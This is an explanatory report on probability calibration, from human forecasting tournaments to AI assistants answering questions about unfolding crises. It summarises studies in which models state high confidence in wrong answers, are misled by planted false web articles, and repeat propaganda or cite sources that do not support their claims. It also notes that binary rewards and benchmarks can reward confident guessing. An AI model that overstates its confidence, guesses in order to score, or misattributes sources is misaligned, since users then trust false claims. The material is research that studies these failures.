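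The project won the tournament by combining forecasts. It gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the combined probability further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when people have different information. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and three people each have one independent piece of evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each person will say 80%, so their average is also 80%, but the combined evidence supports about 98%. If they had all read the same news agency report, 80% would be right. Several runs of one model over the same search results are much closer to this second case.

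*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers the tournament's first two years, found that people who updated their forecasts more often and deliberated longer were more accurate. The project didn't assign these habits at random, so careful people may have these habits and also be more accurate for other reasons. Forecasters often conclude that they should make frequent small updates. That suits a question about an election months away, but in a crisis a large update is sometimes right. If an army that rarely admits its strikes admits one, raising the probability that it was responsible from 50% to 97% can be correct.

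### What rounding costs

Many analysts think world politics is too uncertain for a difference between 60% and 65% to mean anything. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding the tournament's forecasts to the midpoints of a few categories and scoring them again. They used the seven categories in current US intelligence guidelines, three categories for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for phrases like "we judge", which convey only that something is likely. The table shows the median increase in the Brier score:

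| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding forecasts to seven categories therefore loses very little accuracy, while rounding to two or three loses a lot, especially for the best forecasters. The largest percentage losses look more serious than they are because superforecasters' scores were often close to zero. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83% raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as high but still good.

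The benefit of precision near 0% and 100% depends on the forecaster's skill. Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal categories and found that rounding the forecasts in the lowest and highest ones made superforecasters' median score 32% worse. The same rounding very slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, presumably because many of their extreme probabilities were too extreme. An assistant with no record of its own calibration should therefore be reluctant to say 99% rather than 95%, but it loses useful information if it reduces every estimate to "likely" or "unlikely".

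### Whether these results apply in a crisis

The tournament's questions had clear answers, but the answers to questions about a crisis often stay in dispute. Stastny and Lehner give a fictional example of a market question about whether there will be a "lethal confrontation" between two groups, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week. "Did a missile hit the depot?" has no such definition, and people could disagree about the answer if debris from an intercepted missile started the fire. Some answers never become certain, as with the explosion at al-Ahli hospital. Researchers who drop these cases may be dropping the ones where people are most often overconfident.

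Scoring also misses events that nobody asked about. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes a 1951 British review of 36 assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". But British intelligence had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. The reviewers also admitted that some equivocal wording left a wide margin for error.

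Most of this research is about the future, while an assistant in the first hours of a crisis mainly has to judge what has already happened. A quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, and Mandel and Barnes didn't score them. Friedman and colleagues expect present and past facts to be easier to judge, since the future adds uncertainty, but they had no data to test this. In a conflict there is a reason to expect the opposite, because the people involved can hide what they have already done, such as launching a missile.

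The most direct evidence about present facts suggests that national security officials are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements about current and future states of the world by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). That implies a Brier score of about 0.33 on those statements, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The officials were especially prone to false positives, in which they judged false statements to be true.

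These officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts were underconfident, but the two groups had very different tasks. The analysts wrote about regions they knew well, and their managers checked the results. The officials answered survey questions while attending military colleges. An AI assistant seems closer to the officials, because it answers questions on any subject without a reviewer, though the officials weren't judging live reports from an emergency. Encouragingly, two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements.

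None of these studies tested people who had to answer within hours. In the Good Judgment Project, the average forecast came 76 days before the question closed. Longer deliberation was linked to greater accuracy, which suggests that haste makes forecasts worse but doesn't show by how much. A person who waits for better evidence in a crisis may also answer too late to be useful.

Analysts also get little feedback. Riehle writes that the ODNI reviewers who grade American intelligence reports check them against every official analytic standard except accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Reviewers can check whether a report describes its sources properly on the day it appears, but may have to wait years to learn whether it was right. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that agencies should measure accuracy anyway, both for predictions and for judgements about the current situation.

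A company that runs an AI research assistant could do this more easily than an intelligence service, because software can record every probability the assistant gives. For the depot, the record would need the exact claim, the time and the probability, such as "a missile caused the explosion, 4 a.m., 50%". Someone would have to check the outcome months later, ideally without seeing the assistant's answer. If investigators still disagreed, the company should count the claim as unresolved and publish the share of unresolved claims alongside the score.

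## Whether language models know how sure to be

A company can keep such a record only if its assistant gives probabilities. The three common ways to get them from a language model differ in cost, and all three can give a high probability for a false claim.

### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. You can use these *token probabilities* to estimate the model's confidence, for example by asking whether a missile caused the depot explosion and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, though the providers of many commercial models don't disclose them. The main problem is that they measure how likely the next token is, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. In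 a longer answer, the probability is split among different wordings of the same claim, so no single number represents the claim.

*Verbalised confidence* is a probability the model states in its answer, such as "70%". It works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often statements made with that confidence are right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking models for their confidence, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate with all three.

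The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. If 12 of 16 runs give a missile as the cause, the estimate is 75%. This takes 16 times as much computation as one answer, which is a lot if each run includes several minutes of searching. The method works well when the model is guessing, because its guesses vary, but it fails when the runs share a mistake, for example because the model found the same copied news report each time.

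A model's stated confidence can help in choosing between its answers even when it is a poor estimate of the probability that they are right. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer difficult search questions 16 times each. A single answer was right 9.3% of the time. Picking the answer with the highest stated confidence raised this to 24.6%, which was better than picking the most common answer. The stated confidence was still far too high overall.

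In most of these tests, the model estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If it answers "no" to a yes-or-no claim with 80% confidence, it gives the claim a probability of 20%. But an assistant could be 99% sure that "the cause is in dispute" is a correct answer without having estimated the probability that a missile was the cause. Getting that estimate requires a question that names the claim, such as "How likely is it that a missile was the cause?"

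### Expected calibration error

Researchers often measure a model's calibration by its *expected calibration error* (ECE). They group its answers by stated confidence, usually into ten groups, and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

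Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.13, so the stated confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average. ECE alone doesn't show how much of that error is overconfidence.

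A low ECE also doesn't show that the confidence is useful. The model in the table got 63 answers right, so it could have had an ECE of zero by giving every answer 63% confidence, with no discrimination. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out this limitation. Researchers therefore often report AUROC too, which measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The model in the table scores about 0.59, which is poor.

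### Why training can produce overconfidence

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Its token probabilities can become well calibrated, but it can still state falsehoods. For example, if someone's birthday appears nowhere in the collection, a model could correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, then state one of them as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a calibrated model must sometimes state such falsehoods, even under ideal conditions.

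Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Asking several times exposed the guess, though each answer looked confident on its own.

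Developers then adjust the model by rewarding some answers over others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that training on human preferences can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. Many reasoning models also learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that such rewards often make calibration worse. This makes sense because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward doesn't encourage a model to say 60% when it is right 60% of the time.

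### The case for penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that public benchmarks have a similar effect, because companies compete on them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six right and scores 76, so it ranks higher although it has made 24 false statements.

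They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score for answering is −0.6 with a 60% chance of being right and 0.2 with an 80% chance. Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still scores 70 and the guesser scores 4.

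The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the rule tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of the threshold. A model that reports certainty whenever it is at least 75% sure would lose no points for overstating its confidence. For an assistant that gives users probabilities, the Brier score is a better test because it depends on the exact probability stated. The rule also treats every abstention alike. "About even, and nobody has published photographs of debris" is much more useful than "I don't know", but neither would earn a point.

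It is less clear how much benchmarks contribute to overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues make a theoretical argument and don't show that changing the benchmarks would change how companies train their models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives more direct evidence about training. Adding a Brier score to the right-or-wrong reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in that reward. It gives zero to any answer stated with 0% confidence, right or wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty for a wrong answer by reporting no confidence in it. Their version always gives a right answer at least one point and a wrong answer at most zero. When they trained three models of 3 billion to 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia with rewards that included calibration, ECE fell by up to 68%, and accuracy stayed competitive under their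 best version.

So developers seem able to train calibration, at least in small models. But penalties for errors mainly discourage guessing, and a model that has read a convincing false report may be 95% sure of its answer and give it despite the penalty. Training would have to include false documents for the penalty to teach the model to doubt them.

### Confidence when models search the web

Searching makes models more accurate, but it can also raise their confidence in the answers they still get wrong. Xuan and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, using questions that it answered wrongly with and without tools. They compared web search with a tool for running computer code. The table shows the average confidence in these wrong answers:

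| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool available | Tool available, with training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

A plausible explanation for the difference between the tools is that faulty code often produces an error message, while a false web page looks much like a true one. Even so, 89% confidence in wrong mathematical answers is very bad. Larger models may behave differently.

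Zhao and colleagues tested much stronger models in June 2026. Their 544 questions have answers that an automated search finds hard to locate, and each model could search and read pages:

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 35% |

Across the 11 models, the calibration error ranged from 31% to 76%. Gemini's result suggests that it stated an average confidence of roughly 85% but was right 13% of the time. These figures overstate the problem for everyday questions, because the researchers removed questions that a search agent answered correctly in several attempts. Some models also left out the confidence figure, which made the results less reliable. Companies have released newer models since. Still, a well-calibrated model would have given low probabilities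 when it couldn't find an answer.

These questions were hard, but the web pages were mostly truthful. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false documents. They gave two models of 8 billion parameters a passage with the right answer, then added two other passages. When the added passages were irrelevant, or on the right topic but unhelpful, average confidence went up. When they supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, although the contradictory evidence should have lowered it, and the models' calibration error rose by roughly a third.

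In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found the same problem in larger models. They built four collections of linked, fictional websites, with 15,476 articles in all, and asked questions that the models could answer only by searching them. In half of the tests, they put one false article at the top of the first search results, while several articles with the right answer were still available. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, but the models' stated confidence stayed high.

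One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave $2.5 million, while the false one gave $8.7 million and described the lower figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. It averaged 6.61 searches and page readings per question with the false article present and 6.45 without it, so it hardly checked more when the articles conflicted.

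The models' instructions included a warning that some sources might be unreliable. People with a similar warning and the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, though they answered only 50 questions from one of the four collections. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test is also harsher than an ordinary search, but an early false report of a missile could easily rank first in the hour after an explosion, before anyone has published a better account.

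Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained models to judge each passage before stating their confidence, using about 2,000 examples. This improved ECE by 10.9% on the type of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. However, under one of their rules, a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. That may work for history questions, but a model has no knowledge of a depot that exploded two hours ago. When reports of such an event conflict, the model should lower its confidence and look for the origin of each report.

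A company could correct an assistant's confidence figures after it gives them, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian analysts' forecasts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* says some correction of this kind is necessary before anyone treats stated confidence as a probability. But a correction based on quiz questions may not work for reports from a war, because models' judgements of their own accuracy tend to get worse when the questions change. *DualStake* (2026) suggests recording confidence after each round of searching as well as at the end. This would show, for example, whether an assistant became surer each time it read another copy of the same report.

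### How much evidence is behind a 50%

One assistant may say 50% because it knows nothing, and another because it has a lot of evidence on both sides. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the prediction the belief's *content* and the amount of evidence behind it the belief's *weight*. They measure weight by how far new evidence changes the prediction.

They use a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. If all chances are equally likely at first, and the coin has landed heads k times in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

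(k + 1)/(n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimated 50% chance of heads, and so do 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% but the second only to about 51%.

The researchers showed nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and calculated how much weight each model gave the old evidence, measured in new tosses. The correct weight is 64 in both cases. The models gave the records a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summaries between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

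When the three smallest models read evidence as a summary, they gave 64 tosses only 0.7 to 3.5 times as much weight as eight tosses, when they should have given eight times as much. In five of six models, a record and a summary led to nearly the same estimate, but the same new tosses then changed that estimate by different amounts depending on which one the model had read. The change was sometimes larger after the record and sometimes larger after the summary.

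Reasoning in writing largely solved the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the summary or the record. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Even a strong model may therefore lose track of the weight of the evidence, but asking it to write the evidence out seems to help.

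The coin example applies to quantities an assistant estimates from past cases, such as base rates and source reliability. If one news site has been right in one of two reports and another in 20 of 40, the next correct report should raise the first site's rating much more than the second's. An assistant with a fixed instruction to treat both as "50% reliable" would miss that difference.

It applies less directly to the missile claim, which is about a single event. Under Bayes' rule, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80%, whatever the 50% is based on. But earlier evidence can change the likelihood ratio. The first witness adds something new when the assistant has only a base rate. But if twenty witnesses have already split evenly over whether they saw a missile, people at the harbour probably couldn't tell, and the twenty-first witness should hardly change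 the estimate.

An assistant that works on a crisis for hours may shorten its notes. If it keeps only "missile: 50%", it can't tell how to weigh the next report. A better note would record that the estimate rests on a rough base rate and one report of unknown origin, and that no witness has come forward. The counts must also be right. The models in the study used the totals they had written down even when they had miscounted, so an assistant that counts three copies of one report as three witnesses would carry the mistake into every later estimate.

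### What AI forecasting results show

AI systems do much better in forecasting contests than the calibration tests might suggest. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. It was the first AI to win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score against the professionals in six seasons. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better:

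| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. The professionals' lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions, and if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. In the spring, with 99 questions, the data were consistent with anything from a bot lead of about 2 points to a professional lead of about 5. Professionals also took the top four individual places in the summer, though only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

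The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that AI has probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system tied to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and the 2026 results have superseded the large leads it cites for professionals on Metaculus. Its point about markets still matters in a crisis, because there is no market price for whether a missile has just hit a depot.

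These results show that AI systems can produce good probabilities when their makers design them for it. Forecasting contests score the probability itself, while in most search tests it is an extra number attached to an answer. Contest bots also do a lot of work for each forecast. The maker of the spring's winning bot says it ran several searches in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. A chatbot that replies within seconds may do none of this, even if it uses the same model.

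The questions also differ from those in the first hours of a crisis. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Like the Good Judgment Project's questions, these have clear answers, while the cause of the depot explosion may stay in dispute. Few people publish false reports to influence the answers.

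Some forecasting habits could even do harm. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions about the coming months, but a bot that followed it on the morning of a surprise attack might dismiss the first accurate reports.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that AI now matches top humans on traditional forecasting questions and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. Researchers could test whether it extends to unverified reports by replaying past crises, as Zlotnick suggested for CIA analysts, and giving models only what a search returned in the first hours. The models' training would have to end before the events, so that they couldn't have learned the outcomes. The test should include false alarms as well as real attacks, since a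 model that always treated the first report as true would otherwise look well calibrated.

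## How accurate AI assistants are on breaking news

Replaying past crises would directly test how assistants handle unverified reports, but most researchers have asked assistants about current news. In one large study, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. In another, the best chatbots answered about 95% of the questions correctly. The researchers set the assistants different tasks, so these results don't necessarily conflict, and neither figure measures how often an assistant is right in the first hours of a crisis.

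### Answers that journalists judged

The 45% comes from the study that the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions were ones that audiences had really asked, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

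- Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. In 20% of answers there was a significant problem. ChatGPT, for example, gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, when that was the figure for the UK alone.
- Sourcing, or whether the cited sources support the claims (31%). Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.
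- Context, or whether a non-expert could understand the issue from the answer (14%). The journalist who rated Gemini's answer about Musk wrote that it had "zero context, nothing".
- Separating opinion from fact. The Radio France programme was satire, and Gemini presented its jokes as news.
- Editorialising, which means adding words that imply a point of view the source didn't express.

Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

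The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and, in the same report, ask for more control over how assistants use their work. Their ratings could still be right, but deciding what counts as "significant" takes judgement, and people with no stake might have been more lenient.

The results for individual questions are more useful for thinking about a crisis. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and 46% of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. These examples fit the EBU's conclusion that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories, but the figure was also 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which was hardly breaking news. The earthquake happened about two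 months before the test, so the assistants had trouble with the death toll long after the confusion of the first days.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. By the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3% in the first study to about 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the second.

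### Fixed questions about the day's news

Chatbots look much more accurate in Suzgun and colleagues' February 2026 multiple-choice test on BBC stories. Of the six chatbots' 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. In 137 cases, the chatbot found the right information but answered in a form that the scoring software couldn't use, so the true accuracy is slightly higher.

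The assistants were much more accurate when they had options to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. That means roughly 30% of the free answers were wrong, which is not very far from the 20% with a significant accuracy problem in the EBU study, so the two studies' results are much closer than their best-known figures suggest.

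The chatbots were also less accurate in Hindi, answering 79% of questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. They wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. The researchers also sent their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Still, an assistant could easily miss the one reporter at the harbour if the press near the depot publishes in a language that search engines cover poorly.

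The chatbots did far worse when a question contained a false detail. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, and one of the options was a description that the BBC had given of the nine victims. There was also a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". The table compares the four models that took this test:

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Noticed the false detail | Correct despite the false detail |
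|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 scored little better than the 17% expected from guessing. Grok often answered correctly without detecting the false detail in the question, apparently because its search had found the correct facts. Claude often detected the false detail but still chose a wrong answer. Claude's mistake may be less harmful to a user in a crisis, as long as its answer mentions the false detail.

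*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses questions without answer options. A language model wrote the questions from groups of articles about the same event, so that answering usually takes several searches. A researcher checked 200 of the questions. Thirteen models used the same search software, with up to five searches and five page visits per question. Their accuracy ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2.

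Accuracy varied widely with the search software. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' software and 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% with the researchers' software to 40% with Anthropic's service. The researchers could only guess why, because the companies disclose little about how these services work. GPT-5.2 also scored higher when it could search more, getting 62.5% with one search and 74.5% with seven, so an assistant that replies within seconds may be giving up accuracy for speed.

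Most of the models also searched more often than they opened pages. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question but only 0.6 page visits, so it mostly worked from the short extracts in the search results. Those extracts may be enough for a name or a date, but relying on them is riskier in a crisis because they can easily leave out who made a claim or that nobody has confirmed it.

The researchers deliberately left out questions whose answers might change. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes death tolls and most other things people ask about while an event is unfolding.

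### False claims that spread online

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or people aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?" In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

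The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of cases. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

Chatbots also failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This standard favors the search engines, so the chatbots' advantage is probably real, though the sample was only 15 stories. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing mostly failed.

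Google objected that few people ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. The first objection is a good reason not to treat the results as average accuracy, but it matters less in a crisis, when false stories are widespread. As for the second, how useful the context is depends on where it appears. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, and a user in a hurry might not read that far.

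NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject. Readers must fill in a contact form to download its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the form appears next to an invitation to work with the company, so alarming results may help it find customers. That calls for caution about NewsGuard's own audits, but it poorly explains the NPR test results, because the chatbots did fairly well and NPR's journalists did the scoring.

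The results of those audits have varied considerably over time. According to NewsGuard (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was about 28%. Part of the increase to 35% may have come from chatbots refusing to answer less often, since a chatbot that refuses can't repeat a falsehood. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that refusals had fallen to zero. Rates also differed widely between chatbots. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Perplexity 47%.

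Full Fact's before-and-after test mostly used pictures and videos with false captions. Before Full Fact published its own articles, the assistants made errors about at least 20 items. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral.

The list of errors after publication has only six entries, so the articles probably helped. But Grok still called the human chain real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A list of errors can't show how often the models were right. Many of the errors came from the Gemini 2.5 models, which were old by August 2026, so the list may make Google's current products look worse than they are.

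Full Fact has since begun a regular benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive topics. However, some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and in a few cases they gave clearly inconsistent answers. A chatbot that answers a question correctly one day may therefore get it wrong the next.

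### Failures during real crises

Tests with prepared questions can miss what happens when many people ask about the same event at once. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that China had flown military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed that a Chinese cargo plane had landed in Iran. Models that treat copies of a report as confirmation are likely to make this mistake.

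In November 2025, a man stabbed passengers on a train near Huntingdon, England, and fake pictures of the attack soon appeared online. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery* reports that Google's picture-search tool called one of them a "still from a BBC news report" and linked to a BBC article. The article was genuine and covered the attack, so it might have reassured a user who clicked the link, but it was not evidence that the picture was real.

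In March 2026, during the war with Iran, people shared a video of a large fire near Glasgow's main railway station with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok agreed with the caption when users asked about it, and called a real photograph of the same fire AI-generated. ChatGPT also placed the video in Tel Aviv when Full Fact tested it, so asking a second chatbot could have falsely confirmed Grok's answer.

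An earlier case dates from late 2024, when Apple's iPhones began to combine news alerts into short AI-written summaries. One appeared under the BBC's name with the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. After complaints, Apple promised better labelling, according to Tech.co's *Study*, and in January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news apps. Suspending them was the better remedy, because users could have learned from a label that AI wrote the summary, but not that it was false.

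These cases show that the errors found in the tests also reach real users during emergencies. They became known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often assistants fail.

### Why the results differ

The format of the questions explains much of the difference in scores between tests. Without search, the chatbots in the BBC-based multiple-choice test still got more than half of the American and Canadian questions right, while no model in LiveNewsBench got more than 21.5%. LiveNewsBench's questions are harder, but they also come without answer options, so a model can't pick the most plausible one.

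Assistants can rank differently depending on whether a study scores their sourcing. Gemini ranked last of the four assistants in the EBU study, largely because of its sources. A later version of Gemini ranked first in the study by Suzgun and colleagues, who did not score sourcing. They did record how often each chatbot cited a source, and found no clear relationship with accuracy. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and came fifth of six, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 85% and came third. A citation is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right, although it lets the user check.

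Accuracy also depends on whether someone has already checked the claim. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight, the best result was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. So a chatbot that does well on debunked claims may mainly be good at finding existing fact-checks. NewsGuard had written a fact-check for every story in the NPR test, but nobody has written one about the depot at four in the morning. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give false information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is typical in the first hours of a crisis.

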